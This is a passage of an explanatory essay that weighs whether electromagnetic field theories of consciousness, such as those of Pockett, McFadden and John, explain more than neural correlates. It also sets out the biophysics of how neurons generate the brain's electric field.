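# Whether electromagnetic field theories of consciousness explain more than neural correlates

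## What electromagnetic field theories claim and what an explanation would have to add

Electromagnetic field theories of consciousness hold that some part of the brain's endogenous field, the electromagnetic field that the brain itself produces, either is conscious experience or carries it. Neurons work by moving charged atoms across their membranes, which produces electric and magnetic fields that spread into the surrounding tissue. Field theorists look for the basis of experience in these fields, while most neuroscientists look for it in which neurons fire and how they connect. The field theorists' idea dates from the 1940s, and a handful of researchers revived it around 2000.

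Suppose a laboratory records a volunteer's brain with electroencephalography (EEG), which measures the brain's summed voltages through electrodes on the scalp. She looks at coloured patches, some shown too briefly for her to notice. Whenever she says she sees red, the recording shows a particular spatial pattern. The pattern is absent when she sees green or when a red patch goes unnoticed. Fifty more volunteers give the same result.

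The researchers can now tell from the recording alone whether someone is seeing red, which is evidence against any theory on which the pattern has nothing to do with colour. But they do not know whether the field matters or only the neurons that produce it, since the two change together. They also cannot yet tell whether the pattern accompanies seeing red or preparing to say "red". And they do not know why this pattern should accompany red rather than green or the taste of salt, or why it should accompany any experience at all.

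The red case is invented, but similar results exist for smell. Jones (2013), in *Electromagnetic-Field Theories of Mind*, describes EEG studies by the neuroscientist Walter Freeman in which odours such as banana and sawdust each had a distinct spatial pattern across the olfactory areas of mammals. When animals learned to associate the odours with rewards, the patterns changed. Jones concludes that the patterns follow awareness of the odour and not just the chemical. They clearly follow more than the chemical, but training also alters what an animal expects and remembers, and the new patterns may reflect those changes instead.

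### Four claims about the field

The weakest claim about the red pattern is that it correlates with seeing red. This implies nothing about the field itself, since the neurons might produce the pattern and the experience each separately. Jones reports this possibility as a common objection to the theories.

A causal claim goes further. If the field causes the experience, then the experience is distinct from the field, and an experimenter who could impose the pattern directly ought to make the volunteer see red. A separate question is whether the field also affects neurons, and so what people say and do. A field that neurons produce but that has no effect on them is epiphenomenal. Hunt, Jones and colleagues (2024), in *Electromagnetic field theories of consciousness*, compare such a field to the whistle on a steam locomotive, but like most field theorists, they think the field does affect neurons.

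A different claim is that the field carries the information in an experience. This means that the field's pattern for red differs from its pattern for green in a way that someone could decode. A hard disk holding a recording of the field carries the same information, but nobody thinks the disk experiences red. A theorist who starts from information must therefore explain why information in the field is conscious when the same information elsewhere is not. According to Jones, the biologist Johnjoe McFadden and the neuroscientist E. Roy John both treat the information itself as conscious. Jones finds it unclear, especially in McFadden's case, how anything so abstract could be felt.

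Another claim is that the pattern and the experience are identical, as water and H2O are. The neuroscientist Susan Pockett wrote in 2000 that "consciousness is identical with certain spatiotemporal patterns in the electromagnetic field". If this is right, the field does not cause experience, because nothing causes itself. It also follows that the same pattern is an experience wherever it occurs, which Pockett accepts even for artificial fields outside any brain.

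Writers on the subject often make several of these claims at once. *Theories of consciousness* (Seth and Bayne, 2022) lists 22 theories with a one-line summary of each. It summarizes electromagnetic field theory as the claim that consciousness is identical to "physically integrated, and causally active, information" in the brain's global field, which combines identity, causation and information. In most of the other summaries, consciousness only "depends on" something. Hunt and colleagues write that fields may be the "primary seat" of consciousness, a phrase that would fit almost any of the four claims.

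The same editorial argues that most physicalist theories are ultimately electromagnetic field theories, whether or not their proponents know it, because the matter of the brain is electromagnetic from the atom up. The physics is sound, but it doesn't settle whether field theories explain more than neural correlates, because a firing neuron and a working kidney are both electromagnetic in this sense. Field theorists differ from other physicalists in claiming that the field matters to experience in some way that an account of neurons and their connections leaves out.

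### Why a correlate is not yet an explanation

The modern search for correlates goes back to a 1990 paper by Francis Crick and Christof Koch. A neural correlate of consciousness is, in Seth and Bayne's wording, the minimal set of neural events jointly sufficient for a conscious state. This means that the experience occurs whenever those events do, and that the set excludes any other brain activity happening at the time. Much of the appeal of this search was that researchers with very different philosophical views could share it. In practice, they found it hard to tell a true correlate from processes that only prepare an experience or follow from it.

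Crick and Koch's own candidate was oscillations in the cortex at 35 to 75 cycles per second. These seemed to accompany awareness in both vision and smell, and suggested how the brain might bind features together. When a colour and a shape belong to one object, the groups of neurons representing them would oscillate at the same frequency and in phase. Field theorists draw on much the same data. When neurons fire in step, their fields add up to a stronger one, so a synchronous oscillation is also a strong field pattern and can be counted as a correlate under either theory.

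The philosopher David Chalmers used Crick and Koch's proposal as a test case in *Facing Up to the Problem of Consciousness* (1995). He argued that even if they worked out every detail, the theory would explain how the brain binds information, and perhaps how it holds that information in memory, but not why anyone experiences it. The theory assumes a link between binding and experience without explaining it. Chalmers also suspects that the brain binds plenty of information that stays unconscious. Koch had openly set experience aside in a 1992 interview that Chalmers quotes, saying "let's first forget about the really difficult aspects, like subjective feelings".

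Most explanations in science are reductive, meaning they show how facts at one level follow from facts at a lower one. Chalmers's example is the gene. Biologists needed to find whatever stores hereditary information and passes it on, and they explained the gene by showing how DNA does this. Someone who still asked why DNA counts as a gene would have misunderstood the word. Chalmers thinks the same method will work, given a century or two, for the abilities that people associate with consciousness, such as telling stimuli apart, reporting on one's own states, or being awake. He calls these the easy problems. Each concerns a function, which can be explained by finding a mechanism that performs it.

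He thinks experience is different. Light reaches the eye, the visual system sorts it by wavelength, and the person sees a vivid red. Someone can understand and accept a complete account of the sorting and still ask why it comes with that felt quality, or with any at all. Philosophers call these qualities qualia. The hard problem is the question of why any physical process is accompanied by experience. The explanatory gap, a term from the philosopher Joseph Levine, is the failure of a physical description to make the answer clear.

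The philosophers Daniel Dennett, Paul Churchland and Patricia Churchland dispute that there is a gap. They point to life, light and heat, where claiming that a physical explanation leaves something out would now look foolish. Chalmers replies in *Moving Forward on the Problem of Consciousness* that these cases were never parallel. Even the vitalists, who thought life needed a special force, were asking how a merely physical thing could perform functions such as reproducing and adapting. Physicists explained why heat expands metals and how it passes from one body to another. They left out only what it is like to feel hot, which is itself a question about consciousness.

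This is a good reply to the analogies, though it does not prove that experience is more than its functions. Chalmers admits that his arguments assume this, and Dennett rejects the assumption. Chalmers adds that most people share it, and that the burden of argument therefore falls on Dennett. For anyone who sides with Dennett, a field theory has no hard problem to solve and should be compared with other theories only on how well it solves the easy ones.

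### Explaining the structure of experience

A theory can explain more than a bare correlation does without solving the hard problem. Seth (2009), in *Explanatory Correlates of Consciousness*, starts from the premise that correlations can constrain an explanation but cannot supply one. He proposes that researchers look for explanatory correlates, which are neural processes that accompany experience and also account for some general property of it. He picks out four such properties: a conscious scene is a single whole with many different parts; it has a point of view; mood and emotion affect it; and people experience themselves as intending and acting. Seth contrasts this approach with looking for the correlate of one isolated experience, such as "pure red", as the imaginary laboratory was doing.

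Seth's treatment of unity and variety shows what the extra work involves. One measure he discusses, causal density, is the fraction of interactions within a system that are causally significant in a statistical sense, where A "causes" B if A's past improves the prediction of B beyond what B's own past allows. Causal density is low if the parts all do the same thing, because no part then adds anything to the prediction of another, and it is also low if the parts run independently. It is high only if the parts are both coordinated and different, the combination Seth wants to capture in experience.

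The choice of measure matters, because two reasonable ways of making "unified yet varied" precise can give different results on the same network. Seth describes a simulation by the computer scientist Murray Shanahan, who built clusters of model neurons and gradually strengthened the links between them. Causal density peaked at a middling strength. Neural complexity, a rival measure, began to rise only once the clusters synchronized, just as causal density was dropping. A field theorist who says that the field is unified just as experience is unified needs a measure too. Without one, the claim is only a resemblance between two uses of the word "unified".

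Seth (2010), in *The grand challenge of consciousness*, hopes that this approach will eventually show why colours are so unlike sounds or smells. He notes that physicists have explained a great deal about the universe without explaining why it exists. He later called this programme the "real problem" of consciousness. In an interview with Richard Bright, *On 'Being You'*, he describes it as explaining, predicting and controlling conscious experiences in terms of what happens in brains and bodies. He hopes the hard problem will fade as this work goes on, without anyone solving it directly.

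*Good Old-Fashioned Artificial Consciousness and the Intermediate Level Fallacy* dismisses the real problem as an easy problem in disguise. That seems half right. An account of why experience is unified may leave open why there is experience at all, and presenting the first as the second would be cheating. But the unity of a visual scene is a feature of experience, and explaining it is worth more than explaining how people report what they see.

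These distinctions give a scale for judging what a theory has achieved:

1. Correlation: a certain field pattern occurs when a certain kind of experience occurs.
2. Prediction of new cases: the theory says in advance what someone will experience in a situation that nobody used in building it, such as a new colour, or a field that an experimenter has altered.
3. Explanation of structure: some feature of experience follows from the physics of the field, for instance that a scene is unified, or that orange looks more like red than like blue.
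4. Explanation of experience as such: the theory makes clear why the physical process comes with any experience.

*A Traditional Scientific Perspective on the Integrated Information Theory of Consciousness* quotes the philosopher John Searle describing a similar progression. Scientists first find a correlation. They then test whether it is causal by producing the correlate in an unconscious subject and shutting it down in a conscious one. Finally, they look for a theory of why these causes have these effects. The causal test belongs at step 2, and the search for a theory covers steps 3 and 4.

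A theory's place on the scale doesn't depend on how much its author claims. Identity is the strongest of the four claims about the field, but a theorist can make it with evidence that only reaches step 1. Success at step 2 doesn't automatically favour the field either, because if neurons produce the field, a theory about neurons may well make the same prediction.

### From Köhler to the present

The first developed field theory came from the Gestalt psychologists, who held that people perceive forms as wholes rather than assembling them from separate sensations. In the 1940s one of them, Wolfgang Köhler, proposed that visual images arise from electric currents spread continuously across the visual cortex. Jones's survey reports that Köhler took the currents to have the same layout as the image, with a dense flow for a figure and a sharp gradient for a contour. This was an attempt at step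 3, since the shape of the current was meant to account for the shape of what one sees. Köhler was guarded about how the currents relate to images, writing that they were "associated with" images or "determined" them. Experiments in the 1950s that put obstacles in animals' cortex turned many scientists against his theory, though later field theorists dispute what the experiments showed.

The neurophysiologist Benjamin Libet returned to the idea in the 1990s. He proposed a "conscious mental field" that arises from the activity of neurons, unifies it and acts back on it. But he thought the field could not be reduced to any physical event or observed directly with any instrument. The philosopher Karl Popper was defending a related view at the time, in which electromagnetic fields link a non-physical mind to the brain.

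Theories proposed around 2000 were based on the brain's physical electromagnetic field. Pockett identified experience with patterns in the field. John argued that a field resonating across many brain regions integrates what separate groups of neurons represent. McFadden's conscious electromagnetic information (cemi) theory identified consciousness with the part of the field that influences action. Laboratories can measure this kind of field, unlike the one Libet proposed.

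Field theorists have since become more organised and are still as ambitious. In a 2024 editorial introducing a collection of papers on the subject, Hunt and colleagues present the theories as able to address the hard problem and the easy ones together. One paper in the collection, by Colin Hales and Marissa Ericson, is titled *Electromagnetism's Bridge Across the Explanatory Gap*. However, the editors say that the central idea, that fields are the primary seat of consciousness, is still a hypothesis.

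Outside this circle, the theories have a small following and many competitors. Sattin, Magnani and colleagues (2021), in *Theoretical Models of Consciousness*, found 29 theories in 68 articles from 2007 to 2017. *Naturalizing perceptual experience* (June 2026) reports that most researchers now favour one of four theories, none of them a field theory: integrated information theory, global workspace theory, higher-order thought theory and recurrent processing theory. *Consciousness in the Brain*, a review published the following month by Perera Molligoda Arachchige, Svet and Svet (2026), places field accounts partly outside its main categories and calls them "active, although generally speculative".

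The fact that few researchers accept a theory is weak evidence against it when more widely accepted theories also have problems. Perera Molligoda Arachchige and colleagues describe a 2025 study in which the COGITATE consortium recorded 256 people to test integrated information theory against global workspace theory, using predictions fixed beforehand. Neither theory's predictions were fully confirmed. Integrated information theory requires sustained connections at the back of the brain, but these did not appear consistently. Global workspace theory requires a late burst of activity when a stimulus ends, and this had only partial support. Both theories had at least made predictions definite enough to fail, whereas the reviewers class field-based proposals as still preliminary.

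## How neurons produce the brain's electric field

How closely the brain's electric field is linked to neurons partly determines whether the field could explain something that neurons do not. Physiologists understand this link well. A neuron contributes to the field mostly when it receives a signal, and much less when it sends one. Researchers can simulate each step from a single synapse to a voltage on the scalp.

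### From a synapse to a dipole

A neuron has a cell body, branching dendrites that receive signals, and an axon that sends them. At rest, its inside is about 70 millivolts more negative than the fluid around it. Most signals pass from one neuron to the next at synapses, where an axon ends very close to another cell's dendrite.

*The Electromagnetic Field Theory of Consciousness* (Pockett, 2012) describes how activity at a synapse produces a loop of current. The axon releases a chemical transmitter, which binds to receptors on the dendrite. Channels in the dendrite's membrane open and positive ions flow in, leaving the fluid just outside slightly negative. The current runs along the inside of the dendrite and leaves through the membrane somewhere else, often near the cell body, making the fluid there slightly positive. It then flows back through the fluid to where it entered.

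Physiologists call the place where current leaves the extracellular fluid a sink, and the place where it returns a source. A sink and a source together make a dipole, a pair of equal and opposite poles. A neuron cannot be a single pole, because the currents across its whole membrane add up to zero at every moment. Ness, Halnes and colleagues (2020) point out in *Computing extracellular electric potentials from neuronal simulations* that a model neuron with no spatial extent therefore produces no field, because its inward and outward currents cancel at the same point.

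### What adds up and what cancels

Pyramidal cells are the most numerous cells in the cortex, and each has a long, thick dendrite running up towards the brain's surface. A cell's sinks and sources can therefore lie far apart, so a lot of current has to travel through the fluid. Buzsáki, Anastassiou and Koch (2012), in *The origin of extracellular fields and currents*, call this arrangement an open field. Neighbouring pyramidal cells are also parallel, so their dipoles point the same way and add together.

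The dendrites of a stellate cell spread out in all directions. If synapses are active on every side, sinks surround the source in the middle and the cell has almost no effect at a distance. This is called a closed field. Buzsáki and colleagues note that perfect cancellation is rare, since input usually reaches some dendrites and not others. Pockett expects the stellate cells in the cortex's fourth layer to produce no measurable field, though she says nobody had tested this. The prediction matters for her account of which patterns are conscious.

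The electric field a neuron produces depends as much on where its input arrives as on the cell's shape. Ness and colleagues simulated 10,000 pyramidal cells from rat cortex and sent them three waves of excitatory input. The first wave reached the lower dendrites and made the fluid there negative and the fluid higher up positive. The second reached the upper dendrites and reversed the pattern. The third was spread evenly over the whole depth and produced hardly any slow signal, although the cells' firing still showed up at high frequencies. A population can therefore be active while contributing almost nothing to the slow field.

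The strength of the field also depends on whether neurons are active in step. If 10,000 equal dipoles are in step, they produce 10,000 times the signal of one. If each is as likely to point one way as the other at any moment, the typical remainder is only the square root of that number, 100. Simulations of scalp recordings in *Detectability of cerebellar activity with magnetoencephalography and electroencephalography* show the same trend. With randomly scattered dipoles, the surviving share of the signal fell below half before ten were active, and almost none survived beyond 10,000. Orderly anatomy isn't enough to produce a large field. The cells of the cerebellum, at the back of the brain, are neatly ordered, but Buzsáki and colleagues report that its fields are normally very small because its circuits work locally and out of step. The fields become large when something outside the cerebellum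 forces those circuits into step.

Action potentials, the brief spikes that neurons send down their axons, contribute little to the brain's electric field, even though they are larger than synaptic responses. *Review on solving the forward problem in EEG source analysis* gives 70 to 110 millivolts for a spike and 0.1 to 10 millivolts for a synaptic response. But a spike lasts about 0.3 milliseconds and a synaptic response lasts 10 to 20, so synaptic responses in neighbouring cells overlap far more easily. A spike also has a positive and a negative phase, which tend to cancel when many cells fire at slightly different times.

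Brake and Khadra (2025), in *Contributions of action potentials to scalp EEG*, used detailed models of more than a thousand neurons to estimate how much spikes contribute to the scalp signal. When they simulated the whole cortex firing 100 times a second, an unrealistically high rate, with each cell firing independently, the spikes' contribution barely reached the noise level of a good amplifier. Neurons firing in a shared rhythm, however, could produce a detectable signal between about 60 and 1,000 cycles per second.

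Pockett contrasts her theory with the view that consciousness lies in particular patterns of firing. But if the conscious field is the slow field, her theory's closest rival is a theory about synaptic currents. These currents result from firing in other cells and are as much a part of what neurons do as firing is.

### The formula, and how far a field reaches

Suppose a current *I* flows out of one point into a uniform conducting fluid. At distance *r* it has spread evenly over a sphere of area 4π*r*², so the current through each unit of area is *I*/4π*r*². By Ohm's law the potential falls in proportion to that current. Adding up the drops from *r* outwards gives a potential of *I*/4πσ*r*. With several currents, the potentials simply add:

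$$\phi(\mathbf{r}) = \frac{1}{4\pi\sigma}\sum_k \frac{I_k}{|\mathbf{r}-\mathbf{r}_k|}$$

Here φ(**r**) is the potential at position **r**, in volts, relative to a point very far away. *I*ₖ is the current, in amperes, that enters the fluid at the *k*th place on a membrane; it is positive at a source and negative at a sink. That place is at position **r**ₖ, and |**r** − **r**ₖ| is its distance from **r** in metres. σ is the conductivity of the tissue, in siemens per metre, and Σ sums the contributions from all the places. The electric field points in the direction in which the potential falls most steeply, and its strength is that steepness, in volts per metre.

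The formula assumes that the field follows the currents without delay, which Ness and colleagues consider safe below about 10,000 cycles per second. It also ignores the diffusion of ions and assumes that tissue conducts equally well everywhere and in every direction. Cortex fits this last assumption only roughly. In one part of rat cortex, conductivity was up to 50 per cent higher along the depth than sideways. The skull doesn't fit it at all, so models of the whole head need separate layers.

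A sink and a source of equal strength, a short distance *d* apart, form a dipole. From far away their contributions to the potential nearly cancel. Along the line through both, the remaining potential at distance *R* is about *Id*/4πσ*R*². The field is how steeply the potential changes with distance, 2*Id*/4πσ*R*³, so it falls with the cube of distance. Moving from 1 mm to 10 mm makes the potential 100 times smaller and the field 1,000 times weaker. These figures assume a dipole much shorter than 1 mm. A large pyramidal cell can span much of the thickness of the cortex, so its field falls off more gently close by.

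Pockett concludes from the cube law that the patterns she has in mind exist only within a few millimetres of the neurons that generate them. This conclusion is reasonable for a single small dipole, but a large synchronous sheet of cells behaves differently. An example is a flat disc of cortex with a radius of 10 mm, packed with upright dipoles that are all active in step. At 1 mm above the disc's centre, only the cells within about 1.4 mm of the centre strengthen the field. Cells further out weaken it, because a dipole's field points the opposite way off to its side. At 10 mm above the centre, every cell strengthens it.

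For such a disc, the field at height *z* above the centre is proportional to *a*²/(*z*² + *a*²)^(3/2), where *a* is the radius. At 10 mm it is only about 2.8 times weaker than at 1 mm. The cube law returns well beyond the disc's radius. The disc is an ideal case, because real cortex is folded and its neurons are never perfectly in step, but more realistic simulations support the same conclusion. Ness and colleagues report that correlated input can raise the power of the signal by orders of magnitude, and that a population receiving it can dominate recordings 1 to 2 mm outside its edge. In *Theoretical Analysis of the Local Field Potential in Deep Brain Stimulation Applications*, neurons filled a ball 5 mm in radius, but only those in an inner region received correlated input. Adding cells inside that region steadily increased the signal, while adding cells outside it made no significant difference.

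But a disc active in step carries very little detail. Neighbouring patches that alternate between positive and negative cancel each other at a distance, and finer patterns cancel closer to the source. In a uniform conductor, the field from a regular pattern that repeats every 3 mm loses more than 99 per cent of its strength within 3 mm. Pockett expects different experiences within one sense, such as red and green, to differ at roughly this scale. If she's right, the part of the field that reaches far is unlikely to be what makes red different from green.

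MacIver (2022), in *Consciousness and inward electromagnetic field interactions*, proposes that the field is strongest near the middle of the brain. He argues that because the skull conducts poorly, more of the current should turn inwards, where fields from all over the cortex would overlap. The skull does conduct poorly, but this keeps current inside the head without focusing it on the centre. Fields from cortical cells weaken with depth, and those arriving from different directions may also cancel. MacIver cites recordings in which deep electrodes picked up signals as large as those at the surface, but active neurons in the deep structures could have produced those signals.

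### What the electrodes pick up

A local field potential is the slow part of the voltage that a fine electrode records in brain tissue, usually below about 500 cycles per second. The name is misleading because the electrode measures a potential, not a field, and Buzsáki and colleagues call it "a regrettable malapropism". EEG records the same activity from the scalp, where one electrode sums activity across 10 square centimetres or more of cortex. Magnetoencephalography measures the tiny magnetic fields produced by currents inside the cells.

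Many neurons must be active together to produce a visible signal at the scalp. In *Inferring neural sources from electroencephalography*, Phillips, Vakilna and colleagues (2026) measure a dipole's strength as its current multiplied by its length. They put one synaptic response at about 20 femtoampere-metres and a visible scalp response at about 10 nanoampere-metres. The scalp response would therefore take about 500,000 synaptic responses even if none cancelled out, and they conclude that it involves millions of synapses. Much of the signal does cancel out. *Divergent Cortical Generators of MEG and EEG during Human Sleep Spindles* cites simulations with realistic cortical folds in which over 90 per cent of the signal cancelled when just 1 per cent of the cortex's dipoles were active at once.

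The skull then blurs what remains of the field, and the folds of the cortex change the pattern that reaches the scalp. A patch of cells on the crown of a fold points straight at the scalp, while the same patch on the wall of a fold would point sideways and produce a different scalp pattern. An EEG pattern that accompanies seeing red is therefore a heavily smoothed trace of the field inside the brain, and it may lack most of the detail that a field theorist cares about.

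### Why a correlation cannot choose between field and currents

According to the formula, the currents and the conductivity of the tissue fully determine the slow field, but a field measured from outside does not fully determine the currents that produced it. For example, a stellate cell in a uniform conductor produces no field outside itself if current leaves at its centre and enters evenly all around it. Any number of such cells could switch on or off without changing the field beyond them.

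Inferring the currents behind a recording is called the inverse problem, and it has no unique solution without further assumptions. The problem arises even with ordinary neurons. Ness and colleagues note that exciting the upper dendrites of a pyramidal cell looks much like inhibiting the lower ones. Similarly, Buzsáki and colleagues note that what looks like the same slow oscillation in two brain regions may come from different cellular events. More electrodes narrow the possibilities, but even perfect measurements over the whole scalp would not uniquely determine the currents.

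Someone who knew the tissue's conductivity and the electric potential at every point inside it, including the spaces between cells, could calculate every current source and sink. At this finest scale, the field and the currents determine each other, so whatever correlates with one correlates with the other. At a coarser scale, many arrangements of current produce the same field. Field theorists therefore need to say which field they mean. A theory that identifies experience with the coarse field implies that all the arrangements that produce it come with the same experience, which a theory about the currents need not accept.

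The red-patch example cannot test this difference, because the volunteer's currents and field change together. Poom (2026), in *Electromagnetic field theories of conscious experience*, suggests that EEG patterns, which most researchers treat as a stand-in for neural activity, may instead be a direct link to the physical basis of experience. That may be true, but the correlations Poom cites would look the same if that basis were the synaptic currents. Scalp EEG also usually has little visible relation to the firing of individual neurons, but this doesn't support Poom's suggestion either. It is expected from the physics, because EEG mainly reflects synaptic input summed over huge numbers of cells.

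### Why dependence does not make the field idle

The currents in the brain completely determine its electric field at a given moment, but the field might still affect which currents flow next. Similarly, the current in a motor's coil determines the coil's magnetic field, and that field turns the motor.

Researchers usually simulate the neurons first and then calculate the field from their currents, without letting the field affect the neurons. Ness and colleagues present this as a common assumption, justified because potentials outside cells are much smaller than the voltage across a membrane. But a calculation that leaves out feedback cannot show that there is none. In *Coupling continuous neural networks to the electromagnetic field in nervous tissue*, beim Graben and Rodrigues (2013) suggest one way to add feedback, by letting the voltage outside a cell shift the threshold at which the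 cell fires. Experiments would have to show whether real fields do this strongly enough to matter.

Because the currents determine the slow field, one could remove φ from the equations and write directly how each current affects every other membrane. A critic might conclude that the field is only a convenience for calculation. But the rewritten equations would still describe cells influencing one another without a synapse between them, and this influence is what the field theorist needs. Whether to call it "the field" is mostly a choice of wording, unless the theorist also holds that the field itself is conscious.

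### What "field or neurons" can mean

Neurons signal electromagnetically, so a literal choice between the field and the neurons makes no sense. Voltage across a membrane drives ions through channels, and changes in that voltage open and close many of the channels. The brain's most intense electric fields are inside the membranes, where about 70 millivolts drop across a few millionths of a millimetre. Potentials in the fluid outside differ by far less, typically well under a millivolt according to *LFPy*, and over much longer distances. Hales and Pockett (2014), in *The relationship between local field potentials (LFPs) and the electromagnetic fields*, treat the brain's electric and magnetic fields as fundamental and recorded potentials as an imperfect view of them. Hales and Ericson later proposed that the fields also have a subjective side.

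The extended field spreads through the tissue across many cells. If it affects cells at all, it affects any within reach, whether or not synapses connect them, whereas a synapse acts on one particular cell, near or far. Some neurons also pass current directly to one another through channels called gap junctions. This communication is electrical, but it is grouped here with synaptic wiring because the current goes from cell to cell without entering the surrounding fluid.

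Networks with the same connections and firing can produce different fields, because the field also depends on where cells sit and which way they point. *On the validity of electric brain signal predictions* (Ness, Tetzlaff and colleagues, 2025) describes how many computer models of networks use neurons without spatial extent. Such a model can reproduce connections and firing but contain no field. The layout of cells also differs between species. In the rat's hippocampus, a structure important for memory, the pyramidal cell bodies lie in a few neat rows. In the human hippocampus they are staggered, so current sources at some cell bodies sit beside sinks on their neighbours' dendrites. Buzsáki and colleagues give this as part of the reason local field potentials there get smaller from rat to cat to primate. On a field theory, this difference in layout could affect experience directly, whereas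 on a theory about wiring it should matter only if it changes how the cells communicate.

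## Which field patterns are said to be conscious

The brain produces an electric field even in dreamless sleep and under anaesthesia, and most of the field in waking life accompanies no experience. A field theory therefore needs a rule that picks out the conscious part. In *The Nature of Consciousness*, Pockett (2000) identified consciousness with "certain" patterns without settling which ones, and by 2012 she counted this vagueness among the main objections to her theory. Field theorists have proposed several rules, some of which conflict. For example, one theory locates experience in the thalamus, while another rules it out there.

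If a rule about which field patterns are conscious follows from something about fields, its success would be evidence for field theories. But a theorist may simply take the brain activity already known to accompany experience and describe the field it produces. A theory about neurons could then use the same rule, so the rule's success would not favor field theories.

### Pockett's neutral layer

Most of the cortex has six layers, numbered from the surface down. Pyramidal cells have their bodies in several of these layers and send long dendrites up to layer 1. Layer 4 contains mainly stellate cells and almost no pyramidal cell bodies. Sensory signals reach layer 4 through the thalamus, a relay deep in the brain. Feedback from other parts of the cortex arrives largely in layer 1.

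Pockett works out what field these returning signals should produce. The fluid becomes negative in layer 1, where current enters the dendrites, and positive around the cell bodies in layers 2 and 3 and in layers 5 and 6. Layer 4, which lies between them, should stay neutral because the dipoles of its stellate cells cancel. She hypothesizes that a field must have this layered pattern to be conscious, but that the pattern alone is not sufficient.

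Pockett based the rule on the anatomy of brain areas whose activity she considers unconscious. In Libet's experiments, brain activity leading up to a spontaneous movement began about 350 milliseconds before people reported deciding to move. Other experiments showed that people misjudge when they willed a movement, and sometimes whether they willed it at all. She concluded that the brain starts voluntary movements unconsciously. She then looked for an anatomical peculiarity in the areas that start them and found that they lack a layer 4.

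This is weak evidence for a general rule. Motor areas also differ from other cortex in their inputs, outputs and cell size, and any of these might matter instead. Nothing in the physics of fields suggests that a neutral layer should make a field conscious.

The field may not have a neutral layer. If no current enters or leaves the fluid in layer 4, the potential there depends entirely on currents elsewhere. In a wide patch of synchronously active cortex, the potential changes linearly with depth between the layers above and below. Since both are positive, layer 4 must be positive too. In a narrower patch the potential can dip in between, but not to zero. Layer 4 is neutral in Pockett's pattern only in the sense that it has no current sources or sinks, so her rule describes where current crosses the membranes rather than the field itself. Someone who thought that consciousness lay in synaptic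 currents could adopt the same rule unchanged.

The rule does have the merit of excluding specific parts of the brain:

- the primary motor and premotor cortex, and several areas on the brain's inner surface, which lack a layer 4
- the hippocampus and part of the olfactory cortex, which have three layers
- the cerebellum, which has no pyramidal cells like those of the cortex
- the thalamus, the amygdala and everything else below the cortex, where there is no comparable layering

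Pockett's main evidence is a 2009 study by Michel Desmurget and colleagues, who electrically stimulated the brains of seven patients during awake surgery. Stimulating the parietal cortex, towards the back of the head, made patients feel an intention or desire to move. Stronger stimulation convinced them that they had moved, although their muscles showed no activity. Stimulating the premotor region made patients visibly move, but they firmly denied having moved.

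Other stimulation studies fit the rule less well. In 1991 the neurosurgeon Itzhak Fried and colleagues reported that stimulating the supplementary motor area, which lies within the excluded premotor cortex, gave some patients an urge to move. In 2013 Josef Parvizi and colleagues stimulated the anterior part of the cingulate cortex in two patients, a region that includes one of the areas on Pockett's list. Both patients described expecting a challenge and feeling determined to overcome it. Neither result refutes Pockett, because stimulation spreads along connections and the experiences may have arisen elsewhere. This limitation also applies to the parietal results she relies on.

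The anatomical evidence has also become less clear-cut. In 2014 one team described a layer 4 with its typical connections in the motor cortex of mice, and another found a layer 4 in that of monkeys. If the human motor cortex has one too, the contrast from which Pockett derived her rule is a matter of degree.

Sensory signals arrive in layer 4, so the rule also implies that they cannot produce experience on their first pass through the cortex, but only after feedback reaches layer 1. Pockett supports this with studies that used a magnetic pulse to briefly disrupt part of the visual cortex. People could lose awareness of motion when the pulse reached the primary visual cortex 80 to 100 milliseconds after the stimulus, by which time signals were returning from other areas.

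She also cites recordings from monkeys that were shown a different picture in each eye and reported which one they saw. In early visual areas, 60 to 80 per cent of cells responded to their preferred picture whether or not the monkey saw it. In two regions of the temporal cortex, about 90 per cent responded only when the monkey saw it. Pockett suggests that these temporal cells start the feedback.

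These results support the importance of feedback, but recurrent processing theory, which is about neurons, explains them just as well. The part of the argument about the field is doubtful. Physiologists who record at many depths in the visual cortex often locate layer 4 by the strong current sink that appears there soon after a flash. So the first pass evidently produces a field in layer 4, perhaps because the dendrites of pyramidal cells run through it.

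Under this rule, Pockett expects no consciousness in any nervous system without six-layered cortex, which would exclude crows. Poom points out that crows and their relatives have no layered cortex but show signs of consciousness resembling those in mammals. He suggests that their brains evolved another way to produce coherent fields.

### The part of the field that people can report

McFadden's rule depends on what the field does, whatever its shape. *The Conscious Electromagnetic Information (Cemi) Field Theory* (McFadden, 2002) defines consciousness as the part of the field's information that is "downloaded to motor neurons". He means that the field influences cells in the cortex that start actions, especially speech, or cells that lay down memories the person can report later, not that it acts directly on the nerves that move muscles.

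McFadden and Pockett disagree about the cortex that starts movements. He expects the conscious field to act there, while she thinks no conscious field can arise there. They also interpret Libet's result differently. McFadden thinks the early activity produces a field too weak to affect neurons. In his account, the field grows as more cells become active, and the person becomes aware of the intention only when the field is strong enough to help start the action or veto it.

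McFadden argues that any field theory needs a way to exclude almost all of the field's information from consciousness. Because every spike disturbs the field, he estimates that the field carries about as much information as the firing of cortical neurons, some 10¹² bits per second. Conscious thinking involves roughly 40 bits per second, or about 10 according to a newer estimate cited by Poom.

McFadden's rule filters field patterns in two stages, the first of which is physical. He estimates that the field induces a voltage of between a few millionths of a volt and about one millivolt across a neuron's membrane, so only a neuron already within about a millivolt of firing would respond. Membrane voltages range over about 130 millivolts, so he estimates that fewer than one neuron in a hundred is receptive at any moment.

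But removing 99 per cent of 10¹² bits still leaves 10¹⁰, so the second stage, the requirement that information reach action or report, must cut the figure by a further factor of 250 million to reach 40. Someone who thinks consciousness depends on neurons rather than a field could make the same reduction by counting only the firing that influences report as conscious. The match with 40 is also unsurprising, because that figure estimates conscious thinking, which researchers know about mainly through what people report and do.

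The rule explains why a strong field need not be conscious. McFadden notes that regular EEG rhythms can be large but contain very little information. He can also use the rule to answer Pockett's observation that scalp recordings do not match experience one to one, since he expects most of the recorded field to be irrelevant. He accepts that the theory therefore makes no firm prediction about which large-scale patterns will accompany experience.

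It is less clear what the rule selects. McFadden holds that all information has some awareness attached to it. He distinguishes the awareness of single particles, the awareness of fields, and consciousness proper, which is field awareness that can communicate. On this view, most of the brain's field has awareness that nobody ever reports. The rule therefore separates what a person can report from what they cannot, which is narrower than separating the part of the field that feels like something from the part that does not.

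### Resonance and rhythm

In *A Theory of Consciousness*, John proposes that consciousness is a physical property of a sustained, resonating electromagnetic field. In his account, the cortex's pyramidal cells receive information from the senses at their lower dendrites and memories at their upper ones. Cells that receive both become more excitable, which turns fragments of sensation into fragments of perception. The cortex and the thalamus then pass signals back and forth, and this reverberation binds the fragments together and sustains the field.

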